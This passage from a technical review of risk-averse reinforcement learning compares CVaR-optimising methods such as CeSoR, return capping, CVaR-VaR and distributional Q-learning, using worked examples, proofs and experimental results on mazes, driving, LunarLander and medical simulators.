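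Hard braking occurs in about 4% of episodes, or roughly 16 in a batch of 400. But the risk level was 0.01, so only four episodes in the batch belong to the tail, and at most three of those can have a non-zero weight. CVaR-PG failed to learn a reasonable policy, and its CVaR was worse than that of an ordinary policy gradient. CeSoR's CVaR cost (the negative of its CVaR return) was 28% lower than the baselines'.

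CeSoR's agent kept a greater distance than the risk-neutral agent, used the accelerator and brake slightly less often, and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. CVaR-PG's agent fell much further behind than it needed to. During training, CeSoR's sampler made turns and hard braking more common until the average return of the sampled episodes was close to the CVaR under the original conditions, as it should be for a sample from the tail.

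### Renting servers for a rare peak

In the third task, the agent rents between three and ten servers for an hour, and both the rental cost and the time users wait reduce its reward. About three requests arrive per second, and each takes one second on average. Once every 72 episodes on average, the arrival rate suddenly doubles and then declines over several minutes. A new server takes two minutes to start, so a queue forms if the agent adds servers only after the peak begins.

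The risk level was again 0.01. The ordinary policy gradient kept four servers by default, which is enough in normal times. CVaR-PG, which trained only on bad outcomes, kept eight at all times. CeSoR, which also learned from ordinary hours, kept five and added more during a peak. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the ordinary policy gradient's and 17% lower than CVaR-PG's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary policy gradient's but 33% lower than CVaR-PG's.

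This task was hard for the sampler because it could change only the frequency of peaks. A useful sample would have one peak in nearly every episode, but if peaks occur at random with an average of one per episode, about 37% of episodes have none and 26% have two or more. The sampled returns never matched the intended tail well, yet CeSoR still had the best CVaR of the three. The sampler failed when the researchers refitted φ to the worst 30% of episodes instead of the worst 20%, although this setting hardly mattered in the other tasks. They note that this failure is easy to notice because the average return of the sampled episodes stays close to the ordinary mean.

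In new runs of the driving and server tasks, both partial versions of CeSoR had a lower CVaR and a lower mean return than the full algorithm. But the paper gives little evidence about how often CeSoR would succeed with a different random seed, because it reports how returns vary across test episodes and computes its confidence intervals by resampling episodes, not by repeating the training many times.

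### Choosing hard tasks instead of bad episodes

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, applies the same sampler to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, such as driving in a new city. The goal is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks. The algorithm, RoML, finds the harder tasks during training and samples them more often. Greenberg and colleagues say this can raise sample efficiency by a factor of up to 1/α.

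The experiments also included a simpler version of RoML that samples tasks as usual and learns only from the worst fraction α. Both this version and RoML beat a risk-neutral agent on a navigation problem. On several continuous-control problems, where the agent moves a simulated body, the simpler version failed to learn at all, while RoML consistently improved the results on hard tasks. This supports the idea that discarding data can be enough to prevent learning, at least when the problem is complex.

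Measuring risk across tasks also removes a restriction on the baseline. CVaR-PG needs the quantile as its baseline because changing the policy moves the edge of the tail. But the policy cannot change how likely each task is, so here the agent can subtract any baseline, including the value estimates that modern policy gradient methods rely on, without biasing the gradient.

The drawback is that this optimizes a different objective. Each task counts by its mean return, so bad luck within a task averages out. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing in every city, no city's mean return is much lower than the others', and the algorithm gives no extra weight to preventing the crashes.

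### Where the approach does not apply

CeSoR and RoML both need a trainer who can choose the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator and sometimes outside one. A company that collects driving data can send its cars out at night or in the rain, but it cannot arrange for a pedestrian to step into the road or change the conditions in logs it has already recorded. If the context covers only part of the randomness, the sampler can make only that part worse, and bad luck from other sources stays as rare as before. A trainer with no control over the conditions needs other methods to get more out of the episodes the agent happens to experience.

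The trainer must also choose a family of distributions for the context, and this choice limits how many sampled episodes fall in the tail. If an agent always takes the short path in the maze, its worst 5% of episodes are those with a payment above about 44, and their average payment is about 76. The sampler can make the guard appear almost every time and raise the mean payment to 76, but an exponential distribution with that mean still produces payments below 44 about 44% of the time. Only about 56% of the sampled episodes would then belong to the tail. That is eleven times as many as before, while perfect tail sampling would give twenty times as many.

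Mead and colleagues stress that the schedule can also fail, because training begins with an almost risk-neutral objective and the agent first moves towards the policy with the best mean. Lowering the risk level can then lead the agent in small steps to a CVaR-optimal policy that is similar, but if that policy is very different, like the long path in the maze, the agent may never leave the risk-neutral one. Oversampling prevented this in the maze, but it requires control over the environment. Without that control, a designer has only the schedule, which on its own led the agent back to the guard.

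## How can the discarded episodes be put to use?

With α = 0.1 and 20 episodes per update, CVaR-PG uses two episodes and ignores the other 18, including those that reached the goal. Four methods published between 2024 and 2026 learn from the ignored episodes too. They need no control over the environment, so a trainer can use them even when there is no way to make bad conditions more common. Some of them did worse in a later side-by-side test than in the papers that introduced them.

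### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, assume that caution matters in only some states. On an empty highway, for example, a cautious driver can behave like any other. Their policy therefore combines two policies:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a|s)

Here πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The agent trains πₙ with implicit Q-learning, which learns from stored data and avoids overestimating the value of actions missing from that data. This training can use every episode collected so far, but CVaR-PG still trains π′ and w on only the tail episodes of the current batch.

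If a tail episode contains an action that the risk-neutral policy πₙ is more likely to choose than π′, the update raises w in that state, so the agent relies less on πₙ there. πₙ also helps with flat tails because it steers the agent towards the goal. At α = 0.1, the CVaR gradient becomes nonzero again once fewer than 10% of episodes fail in the same way.

Luo and colleagues first tested the mixture on a 6-by-6 version of the Guarded Maze at α = 0.1, with 50 episodes per update. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10. One cell on the shortest route adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. They used the best risk-neutral policy as πₙ. Plain CVaR-PG had a zero gradient most of the time and learned nothing useful, while the mixture learned the safe route. After training, w was high only near the start, because the safe route differs from the risk-neutral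 policy only in its first move.

In the other tests, the agent also had to learn πₙ. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, the reward for landing on the right included added noise with a standard deviation of 100. The mixture earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent but landed on the left more often. Its risk-neutral component showed no preference for either side, so the preference for the left came from the adjustable component. In HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated walking robots, CVaR-PG stayed near the starting point, while the mixture walked away from the noisy region.

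Using a risk-neutral policy trained in advance worked in the small maze but not with a neural network in LunarLander. When Luo and colleagues trained the risk-neutral network for 3,000 episodes and then froze it, the mixture learned a worse landing policy. They suspect that the network had been trained mostly on states along its usual route and performed poorly elsewhere.

The mixture can also fail when the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies conflict. In the LunarLander test above, the noise has a mean of zero, so landing on the left doesn't lower the average return. When Mead and colleagues added 70 points for landing on the right, making that side better on average, the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

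On the driving task from the CeSoR experiments, with α = 0.05 and 80 episodes per update, the mixture beat CVaR-PG but did slightly worse than CeSoR, which controls the leading car's behaviour. Adding CeSoR's risk-level schedule to the mixture sped up early learning but did not change the final mean return.

### Forecasting which episodes will end in the tail

CVaR-PG waits until an episode ends and then gives it a weight of zero if it is not in the tail. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) instead reweights each cost (here, each reward) by its predicted contribution to the objective. A separate learning procedure estimates the weights, and an otherwise ordinary risk-neutral policy gradient algorithm can use them.

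To see why this works, let q be the VaR and suppose returns are continuous and undiscounted. Then α times the CVaR is the mean of R over all episodes, with R replaced by zero outside the tail. Let pₜ be the probability that the episode will end in the tail, given everything up to and including the reward rₜ. By the tower property,

α · CVaR_α(R) = E[p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …]

In the coin example, the tail of the policy that always gambles consists of the returns 0 and 4 at α = 0.5. After either coin result, the episode has a 50% chance of ending in the tail, so the coin contributes 0.5 × 0 or 0.5 × 4, an average of 1. The gamble contributes nothing, because any episode in which it pays 8 ends outside the tail. Dividing 1 by α gives the correct CVaR of 2.

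Each forecast must take into account the reward it multiplies. If the agent made each forecast just before the reward arrived, every forecast in this example would be 0.5, and the formula would give 6, the policy's mean.

With these weights, an episode that ends well can still contribute through its early steps, when a bad ending was still possible. Averaging over possible endings can also reduce noise. But the weighted rewards alone do not give the CVaR gradient, which requires subtracting the quantile q from every tail return. Without that subtraction, if q = 10, an episode that returned 9 would score 9 and one that returned 11 would score 0, so training would favor the worse result. Subtracting q from each tail return changes the scores to −1 and 0.

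The method's weakness is that it depends on a good forecast. According to Luo and Delage, the forecaster takes the current state and the reward so far as inputs, and a neural network may not learn this function reliably. The right forecast also changes whenever the policy does.

### Capping the returns

Return capping avoids the forecast by keeping every episode and replacing its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. The agent still gets credit for a successful episode but gains nothing from exceeding the cap.

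CVaR-PG had a zero gradient at α = 0.2 in the earlier batch of three failures at −32 and seven successes between 5 and 10. If returns are capped at 5, their average is −6.1. Each success is then 11.1 above the average and each failure 25.9 below it, so the update can reinforce the actions taken in the successes and discourage those taken in the failures.

Mead and colleagues prove that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if C is the VaR of the optimal CVaR policy π*. For any policy, one can write the capped mean as an average over quantiles and split it at α:

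E[min(R, C)] = ∫₀^α min(VaR_x, C) dx + ∫_α^1 min(VaR_x, C) dx

The first integral is at most α times the policy's CVaR, which is at most α times the best CVaR. The second is at most (1 − α)C. The policy π* reaches both upper bounds, because its quantiles are at or below C up to level α and at or above C beyond it. Any other policy that maximises the capped mean must reach both too, so its CVaR is also the best possible.

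In the coin example at α = 0.5, the right cap is 7. The capped means are 5 for "always safe", 4.5 for "always gamble", 5.25 for "gamble only after 0" and 4.25 for "gamble only after 4". "Gamble only after 0" has the highest capped mean and also the highest CVaR.

#### Finding the cap

The designer rarely knows the VaR of the optimal policy, so Mead and colleagues estimate the cap during training. After each update they move C part of the way towards the VaR of the latest batch:

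C ← C + η(VaR − C)

A smaller step size η makes the cap less sensitive to a single batch. They used values from 0.2 to 0.8.

This rule can bring back the flat tail. In the batch above, the VaR at α = 0.2 is −32. If the cap fell to that value, all ten capped returns would be −32 and the agent would learn nothing. Mead and colleagues therefore set a floor on the cap C. With a floor of −31, a success counts as −31 and a failure as −32, and this small difference is enough to point the update in the right direction.

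The floor must not exceed the VaR of the optimal policy. Any policy's CVaR is a safe floor because it cannot exceed the best CVaR, which cannot exceed the optimal policy's VaR. In many tasks the designer can easily work out the CVaR of doing nothing. Mead and colleagues set the floor slightly above that value and assume the floor is still low enough.

The proof holds for the correct cap, but it doesn't show that the rule will find that cap. In the coin example, an agent that always takes the safe payment has a VaR of 3, so the rule sets C = 3. "Always safe" has the highest possible capped mean at that cap, so neither the policy nor the cap changes, and the agent's CVaR stays at 3 although 3.5 is possible. A floor based on another policy's CVaR cannot help, because it would be at most 3.5, and "always safe" still has the highest capped mean at that cap.

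#### A reward at every step

Mead and colleagues spread the capped return over the episode. If Rₜ is the total reward after step t, the agent receives

min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C)

These differences add up to min(R, C), apart from a constant that no action can affect. The agent can therefore judge each action by the rewards that come after it, which plain CVaR-PG does not do.

Without discounting, this is the same reward that Muni and colleagues derived for value iteration. Let b = C − Rₜ₋₁ be the remaining threshold before the step and r the new reward. Since min(x, C) = C − (C − x)⁺, the difference becomes

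[C − (b − r)⁺] − [C − b⁺] = b⁺ − (b − r)⁺

The right-hand side is how much the step reduces the shortfall. Muni and colleagues use it to solve for all thresholds at once, while return capping uses a single threshold that changes during training.

The two rewards differ with discounting, because the remaining threshold grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. Luo and Delage point out that the capped rewards add up to the capped return only when γ = 1. Mead and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward 160 steps later has a fifth of the weight of an immediate one. Their agents therefore maximised something slightly different from the objective in the proof.

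### Where return capping helped

Mead and colleagues trained the return-capping agents with PPO and compared algorithms at the same number of environment steps. Because CVaR-PG and CVaR-PPO discard most episodes, they had either fewer episodes to learn from in each update or fewer updates. The comparison uses whichever option worked better.

The betting game starts with 16 tokens and has six rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning. In the vehicle routing task, a car crosses a network of roads to a goal worth 80 points. A highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A lane takes 7 units with probability 0.7 and 8 units with probability 0.3. The highway is faster on average (6.4 units against 7.3) but can take much longer. The mazes have a short route past a guard and a longer safe route.

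| Task | Return capping | CVaR-PPO | CVaR-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game, α = 0.2 | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR | Bets almost nothing, CVaR near 0 |
| Vehicle routing, α = 0.05 | High CVaR | Similar in six of eight runs, never reaches the goal in the other two | Much slower |
| Continuous maze, α = 0.05 | Safe route in all six runs | Safe route in two of six runs | Never reaches the goal |
| LunarLander with the extra 70 points, α = 0.2 | Lands on the left | Lands on the left but stays too cautious | Never learns to land |

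In a second maze, made of discrete cells, CVaR-PPO also found the safe route every time, but return capping needed about half as many environment steps. In vehicle routing, return capping's advantage is mainly reliability. Two CVaR-PPO runs failed on that task, and Mead and colleagues leave them out of the main plot but show them in an appendix.

The choice of floor hardly mattered in vehicle routing. In the betting game it changed the results, but return capping beat the baselines with all three floors tested. In both mazes the floor determined which route the agent learned. Setting it at the VaR of the optimal policy, the theoretically correct cap, worked worst, and the agent settled on the short route.

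Mead and colleagues explain this by the order in which the agent discovers the routes. In the discrete maze, the short route takes 6 steps and the safe one 14, so the agent usually finds the short one first. If the cap is high, the agent quickly learns to prefer that route and stops exploring. With a floor of −90, a lost agent receives a return of −100, but any successful route counts as −90 unless the guard's penalty is very large. The agent then has no early reason to prefer the short route, so it has time to discover the safe one.

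But a low floor is not always better. In LunarLander, a floor based on a conservative policy did not reliably lead to the best policy. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy as the floor, and finding that policy took 400,000 extra environment steps. They also plotted the results with these steps included.

### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to α, and VaR has a correct recursion for finding the best policy. Luo and Delage use this to add a second learning signal to CVaR-PG. Their objective is

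(1 − ω) CVaR_α(R) + ω E[VaR_β(R)], with β drawn uniformly between 0 and α

The second term also equals CVaR, so the weight ω changes how the agent estimates the objective's gradient but not the objective itself. The combined method is called CVaR-VaR.

#### Quantile values for each state

A neural network estimates several quantiles of the future return from each state. The experiments used ten, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Policy A has ten equally likely returns, so the correct quantiles at the start are those returns (−20, 2, 4 and the rest). To keep the quantiles in order, the network outputs the lowest one and then the non-negative increase from each quantile to the next.

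The network learns these values by quantile regression. Each target is the reward plus a discounted quantile of the return from the next state, at a level drawn at random between 0 and 1. The estimate at level 0.15 rises by 0.15 of a step if the target is above it and falls by 0.85 of a step if the target is below. These changes balance when 15% of targets are below the estimate. Every episode provides targets, whether its return was high or low.

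#### Following the level through an episode

The agent also needs to know which quantile matters at each point in an episode. Luo and Delage track it as follows:

1. Draw a starting level between 0 and α, and look up the value of the first state at that level. This value is the target return.
2. After each reward, subtract the reward from the target and divide by γ.
3. Find the lowest level at which the next state's value reaches the new target. Use that level, and its value, for the next step.

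Suppose an agent in the coin example always gambles and draws a starting level of 0.35, which corresponds to a return of 4. If the coin pays 0, the agent still needs 4. The gamble's quantiles are 0 up to level 0.45 and 8 from level 0.55, so the new level is 0.55. If the coin pays 4, the agent needs nothing more and the level falls to 0.05.

The advantage of an action is the current level minus the probability that the result falls below the current quantile value. At level 0.15, an action with a 5% chance of falling below this value has an advantage of 0.10, and an action with a 40% chance has an advantage of −0.25. This directly reinforces actions that lead to success, which removes the blindness to success. Luo and Delage average this calculation over different numbers of steps to reduce noise.

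This signal measures how often the result falls below the quantile but not how far, so a shortfall of 1 has the same effect as a shortfall of 1,000. Averaging over several quantile levels in the tail can make up for this, but with ten levels and α = 0.1, only the level 0.05 lies inside the tail. The remaining information about the size of the shortfall must then come from the CVaR gradient, which does depend on it.

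#### The weight and the missing proof

Luo and Delage prove that their value updates converge if the policy can depend on the quantile level as well as the state. They also prove that, with a finite set of actions, a softmax policy and a small enough step size, no policy update lowers any of the values.

The experiments use a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state. The proven result for this version is weaker. The best Markov policy for VaR maximises the advantage if the network already contains that policy's quantile values. Whether the updates reach this point from an arbitrary start is an open question.

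As a safeguard, they reduce ω to zero during training, so that the final updates are ordinary CVaR-PG and have its convergence properties. In LunarLander, they kept ω at 0.5 for the first 40% of the updates and then lowered it steadily to zero. In InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, they used 0.5 for the first 25% and zero afterwards. In the maze, however, they kept ω at 0.5 throughout, so that result lacks the same theoretical support.

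The two signals can also have unequal influence at a weight of 0.5, because the CVaR gradient grows with the size of the rewards, while the quantile advantages are differences between probabilities. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the CVaR gradient ten times as large and leave the quantile gradient unchanged. A good value of ω for one task may therefore be wrong for another.

### The methods on the same tasks

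Luo and Delage compared the four methods with plain CVaR-PG, using 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds. The maze had the same step penalties, goal reward and noise as the one used to test the mixture. LunarLander again had zero-mean noise on the right, but without the extra 70 points. In InvertedPendulum, the agent earned 1 point per step for up to 300 steps, and every step to the right of a line added noise with a standard deviation of 10.

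| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | LunarLander, α = 0.2 | InvertedPendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-PG | Fails | Learns slowly | Learns slowly but avoids the noise |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than CVaR-PG | Faster than CVaR-PG, slower than the others |
| Predictive CVaR-PG | Improves, then fails | Fails | High return but does not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but the safe route only in some runs | High return, lands on the left less reliably | High return but does not reliably avoid the noise |
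| CVaR-VaR | Quickly learns the safe route | High return, lands almost always on the left | High return and avoids the noise |

CVaR-VaR was the only method that combined a high return with reliable caution in all three tasks. But only the maze required the agent to give up some average return for safety. In the other two, a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer the noisy region, so avoiding it doesn't lower the average return. Mead and colleagues had added the 70 points to LunarLander to avoid this problem.

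### Why methods that worked before did badly here

Mead and colleagues let the cap in return capping move and gave it a floor, whereas Luo and Delage fixed it at 0 in the maze, which is the VaR of the best policy. That value is correct according to the proof, but Mead and colleagues' own agents had settled on the short route with the same setting. Luo and Delage's failed runs therefore agree with the original paper's results.

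In InvertedPendulum the fixed cap seems to have been too low. With γ = 1, an agent that balances for all 300 steps and avoids the noise always returns 300, so the correct cap is 300. Luo and Delage tried values from 230 to 290 and used 230. If an agent balances throughout but spends 75 steps in the noisy region, its return has a standard deviation of about 87. This noise lowers its mean capped return by about 35 with a cap of 300, but by only about 10 with a cap of 230, so the lower cap gives the agent much less reason to avoid the region.

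The networks also had different inputs. Mead and colleagues gave the policy the reward so far, while Luo and Delage compared Markov policies and, in their maze, gave the policy and value networks only the agent's coordinates. The capped reward depends on whether the agent has already reached the cap, and a value network cannot infer this from coordinates alone.

Batch size and the training algorithm matter too. In the mazes, Mead and colleagues made six passes over each batch with PPO. Luo and Delage removed PPO's clipping from every method so that it could not affect the comparison. This makes the learning signals easier to compare but does not show how return capping would have performed in its original form.

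Smaller batches may also have hurt the mixture. In InvertedPendulum, its tail shrank from six episodes per update in the 2024 tests to four. But batch size cannot explain everything, because in LunarLander the tail grew from three episodes to four, as α rose from 0.1 to 0.2 while the batch shrank from 30 to 20. Luo and Delage consider the small improvement in LunarLander consistent with the earlier results. They add that the mixture is sensitive to its settings because it learns from both new and stored episodes.

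Luo and Delage blame the forecaster for predictive CVaR-PG's problems. They fixed this method's tail threshold too, setting it to 0 in the maze. An untrained agent almost always returns less than that, so a good forecast is close to 1 at first and the agent learns from nearly unchanged rewards, which would explain its early progress. Once some episodes return more than 0, the forecaster has to distinguish them from the rest, and a poor forecast then distorts the rewards.

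Luo and Delage left out HalfCheetah and Ant, where the mixture had most clearly outperformed CVaR-PG. They had noticed that agents in these tasks can earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which makes it hard to say what cautious behaviour would look like. This also weakens the 2024 results, in which the robot's final position was taken as the sign of caution.

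## Can Q-learning and distributional methods maximise CVaR?

CVaR policy gradient methods can update only after an episode ends, because only then is it clear whether the episode belongs to the tail. Q-learning updates its estimates after every transition and can reuse stored transitions. Researchers have adapted it to CVaR since about 2018, mostly by learning the whole distribution of the return instead of its mean. The most common adaptation maximises neither static nor nested CVaR. The methods that correctly target static CVaR all track a threshold during the episode.

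### Learning the whole distribution

Ordinary Q-learning estimates the mean future return after taking action a in state s. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of that return, Z(s, a), which obeys its own Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state s′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the basic result from 2017 that repeatedly applying this equation for a fixed policy converges. The proof measures the distance between return distributions by the Wasserstein metric, which is the average gap between their matching quantiles.

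A typical implementation stores N quantiles for each state and action, at levels 0.5/N, 1.5/N and so on. After each transition, the agent discounts each quantile of the next state's return and adds the reward, which gives N targets. Quantile regression then moves each stored quantile slightly towards the same quantile of these targets, as in Luo and Delage's method. The agent discards no episodes, since transitions from good ones also improve the estimates.

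With N = 100 and α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate is the average of the lowest five quantiles. This takes little computation, but it can miss rare disasters. The lowest stored level is 0.005, so the earlier failure, with probability 0.002 and a loss of 1,000, does not affect the correct value of any stored quantile. The agent then overestimates the CVaR by about 40.

### Choosing the action with the highest CVaR

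*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) avoids fixed quantile levels by giving the network the level as an input. Averaging the network's output over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean, while drawing them uniformly between 0 and α gives the CVaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for costs, where the upper tail is the bad one.

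This suggests a simple rule: in every state, take the action whose future return has the highest CVaR at level α. The agent uses this rule both to act and to pick a′ in the learning target. Dabney and colleagues tried risk-sensitive rules of this kind on Atari games and, according to Lim and Malik, acknowledged that the resulting behaviour did not always match their expectations.

Lim and Malik prove that the rule can fail to maximise either kind of CVaR, even when a Markov policy is optimal. Two versions of the earlier two-attempt task show why. Again, α = 0.5, each attempt fails with probability 0.6, and one success earns 1.

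In the first version, the agent chooses at the start between the task and a sure 0.1. Under the rule, it chooses the task because the task's static CVaR is 0.28, but an agent that maximised nested CVaR would take the 0.1.

In the second version, the agent must make the first attempt, and if it fails, the agent can try again or accept 0.1. A second attempt fails more than half the time, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0, and an agent following the rule accepts 0.1. Then 60% of episodes return 0.1, so the static CVaR is 0.1, whereas always trying again would give 0.28.

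The rule goes wrong in the second version because it applies α = 0.5 to a state that the agent reaches only after a failure. The worst half of all episodes makes up 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the episodes that reach this state. At a risk level of 0.83, trying again has a CVaR of 0.28, which is higher than the sure payment.

### Lim and Malik's correction

Lim and Malik keep the distributional learner but change how it chooses actions:

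1. At the start, take the action with the highest CVaR at level α, and set the remaining threshold b to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward, update b as in Bäuerle and Ott's method.
3. From then on, take the action with the smallest expected shortfall, E[(b − Z(s, a))⁺].

In the second version of the task, the α-quantile under the best policy is 1. After a failure, b is still 1, so the agent tries again, which leaves an expected shortfall of 0.6 instead of the 0.9 it would have with the sure payment.

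The learning target uses the same rule, with the threshold b that the agent stored with each transition. The agent learns one distribution per state and action rather than one for every threshold, which saves a lot of data. But if the agent's later choices depend on b, so does the distribution of the future return, and a single distribution cannot capture that dependence.

A change to the coin example shows the problem. Suppose that after the coin has paid 0 or 4, the agent can either stop with a sure 2.5 or go on to the usual choice between 3 and the gamble. With a starting threshold of 7, the agent should go on in both cases, gambling after a 0 and taking the 3 after a 4, for a CVaR of 3.5 at α = 0.5. But the stored distribution for "go on" mixes both cases, giving 3 with probability 1/2 and 0 and 8 with probability 1/4 each. After a 4, the remaining threshold b is 3, and going on appears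 to leave an expected shortfall of 0.75, while stopping leaves 0.5. The agent therefore stops after a 4, which lowers its CVaR to 3.25.

The starting threshold can also settle on the wrong value, just as the cap can in return capping. In the original coin example, an agent that starts with a threshold of 3 stays with "always safe".

Lim and Malik prove only that if a unique Markov policy maximises CVaR and some further conditions hold, its return distributions are a fixed point of the new update. They leave open whether learning reaches this fixed point from other starting points, though it did on simple tasks, and it sometimes even found history-dependent policies. Luo and colleagues add that the update's behaviour is generally unknown while the current policy is not optimal. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, likewise describe the method as a solution for the special case that needs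 no extra state variable.

The experiments favour the correction, with some reservations. One task had three decisions, each between a riskier reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a safer one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). The correction had a higher CVaR than the highest-CVaR rule at every level tested. The rule is too cautious in this task. At the last decision it chooses the safer reward for any α below about 0.83, but over the whole episode the riskier one is better down to about 0.63, because independent gains and losses partly cancel.

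Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise an option to sell a stock. They fitted a price simulator to 2005–2015 data for the ten largest Dow Jones stocks, then tested the agents on simulated prices and on real prices from 2016–2019. The correction did better than the highest-CVaR rule and a risk-neutral agent, especially at small α. However, this test suits the method because the only reward comes when the agent exercises the option. This means b depends only on the time, which is already part of the state, so a Markov policy is optimal.

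On the Atari game Asterix, a harder test, the corrected agent had the best CVaR overall across three random seeds after 30 million steps at α = 0.25. The highest-CVaR rule did worse than the risk-neutral agent in both mean and CVaR. With a discount factor of 0.99, these scores mainly reflect the early part of the game. Lim and Malik also point out that stored thresholds go out of date when the policy changes, and they have no remedy yet.

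### Exploring with an optimistic distribution

A learner also has to decide which unfamiliar actions to try. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, make the learned return distribution optimistic. If the agent has tried an action n times in a state, their method moves a probability of c/√n from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, where c is a constant.

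Suppose the estimated distribution consists of policy A's ten returns and c = 1. After 25 visits, the method removes a probability of 0.2, which eliminates the returns −20 and 2 and raises the CVaR at α = 0.2 from −9 to 5. After 100 visits, it removes only −20, and the CVaR is 3. With more visits, the estimate falls back towards −9. The agent therefore tries actions whose dangers it has not yet confirmed and stops choosing them once the evidence shows they are dangerous.

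The shift comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Thomas and Learned-Miller used to derive a lower bound on CVaR. Here it gives an upper bound. Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a large enough c, the estimates converge to values that are at least the true CVaR with high probability, at every risk level at once. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy in a finite task, but not learning a policy, for which they use the highest-CVaR rule. They acknowledge that a policy without memory of past rewards can be suboptimal.

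With large state spaces, a neural network estimates how familiar each state and action is, which replaces the visit count. They tested the method at α = 0.25, with ten runs per setting, on three simulated problems:

- In machine replacement, the agent moves along a chain of 25 states. At the end it can replace the machine at a cost of about 10, or keep it at a cost that averages 8 but varies widely. The method quickly found the best policy, which is to replace the machine only at the end.
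- In HIV treatment, the agent picks one of four drug combinations every 20 days for 1,000 days. The method learned faster than random exploration and than an implicit quantile network.
- In type 1 diabetes, the agent picks an insulin dose after each meal. Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested on three others.

For the diabetes patients, they also counted the training episodes with dangerously low or high blood sugar, and compared the counts with those from the same algorithm using random exploration.

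| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The reduction comes from faster learning, not from caution during training. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, because an optimistic agent will try dangerous actions at least a few times.

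### Predictive CVaR Q-learning

Q-learning can also work directly on the state that includes the remaining threshold b, but in the classical formulation the only reward comes at the end of the episode. In *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, Kim and Min (2026) break up this reward by forecasting whether the episode will end in the tail, as they did in their earlier policy gradient method.

The agent learns two functions, where R′ is the return from the current step to the end, without discounting:

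- The tail probability g(s, b, a) is the probability that R′ ≤ b.
- The tail value f(s, b, a) is the expectation of R′, with R′ replaced by zero whenever it exceeds b.

The expected shortfall is then bg − f, so the agent chooses the action with the highest f − bg. Both functions satisfy a recursion:

g(s, b, a) = E[g(s′, b − r, a′)]

f(s, b, a) = E[f(s′, b − r, a′) + g(s′, b − r, a′) r]

At the end of the episode, f is 0, and g is 1 if b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The last term in the second equation acts as an immediate reward, weighted by the forecast.

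In the coin example with a threshold of 7, suppose the coin pays 0. The gamble has f = 0 and g = 0.5, so its score is −3.5, and the safe payment has f = 3 and g = 1, for a score of −4. After a 4, b is 3, and the safe payment scores 0 against −1.5 for the gamble. Working back to the start gives

- g = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75
- f = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5

The overall score is 3.5 − 7 × 0.75 = −1.75, and the CVaR is 7 − 1.75/0.5 = 3.5, as it should be.

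Kim and Min prove that switching to the actions with the highest f − bg never lowers the value for any state and threshold, and so never lowers the best achievable CVaR at any risk level. If no such switch is possible, the policy is optimal. The theorems assume continuous returns and exact knowledge of f and g. They do not show that the sampled algorithm converges.

To counter blindness to success, the agent sometimes takes a random action, and it starts each episode with a random threshold near the current best estimate. A high threshold makes the agent more willing to take risks, because nearly every return then falls below the threshold and more reward always helps. The spread of the thresholds shrinks to zero during training. Each stored transition updates f and g for a whole grid of thresholds, as in Muni and colleagues' Q-learning.

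Both experiments use α = 0.1. The first is a short decision tree with noisy rewards, where the agent has two chances to leave the risky branch for a guaranteed reward. The second is an 8-by-10 grid in which moves go in an unintended direction with probability 0.3. Reaching the goal gives a reward of about 50, and hitting an obstacle gives a penalty of about 50 and ends the episode.

| Task | Risk-neutral policy | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
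|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closes about 90% of the gap to the optimum in the tree and half of it in the grid. In both tasks, Q-learning with the shortfall as a final reward was less stable, and in the tree it converged to a worse policy. In the grid, even the best possible value is below −50, so collisions probably dominate the worst tenth of episodes whatever the agent does.

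Kim and Min write that the best policy in the tree takes the first guaranteed reward if the initial reward is −0.2 or less, but the inequality appears to be reversed. After a very low initial reward, every option leaves the agent below the threshold, so only the mean matters, and the risky branch has the higher mean.

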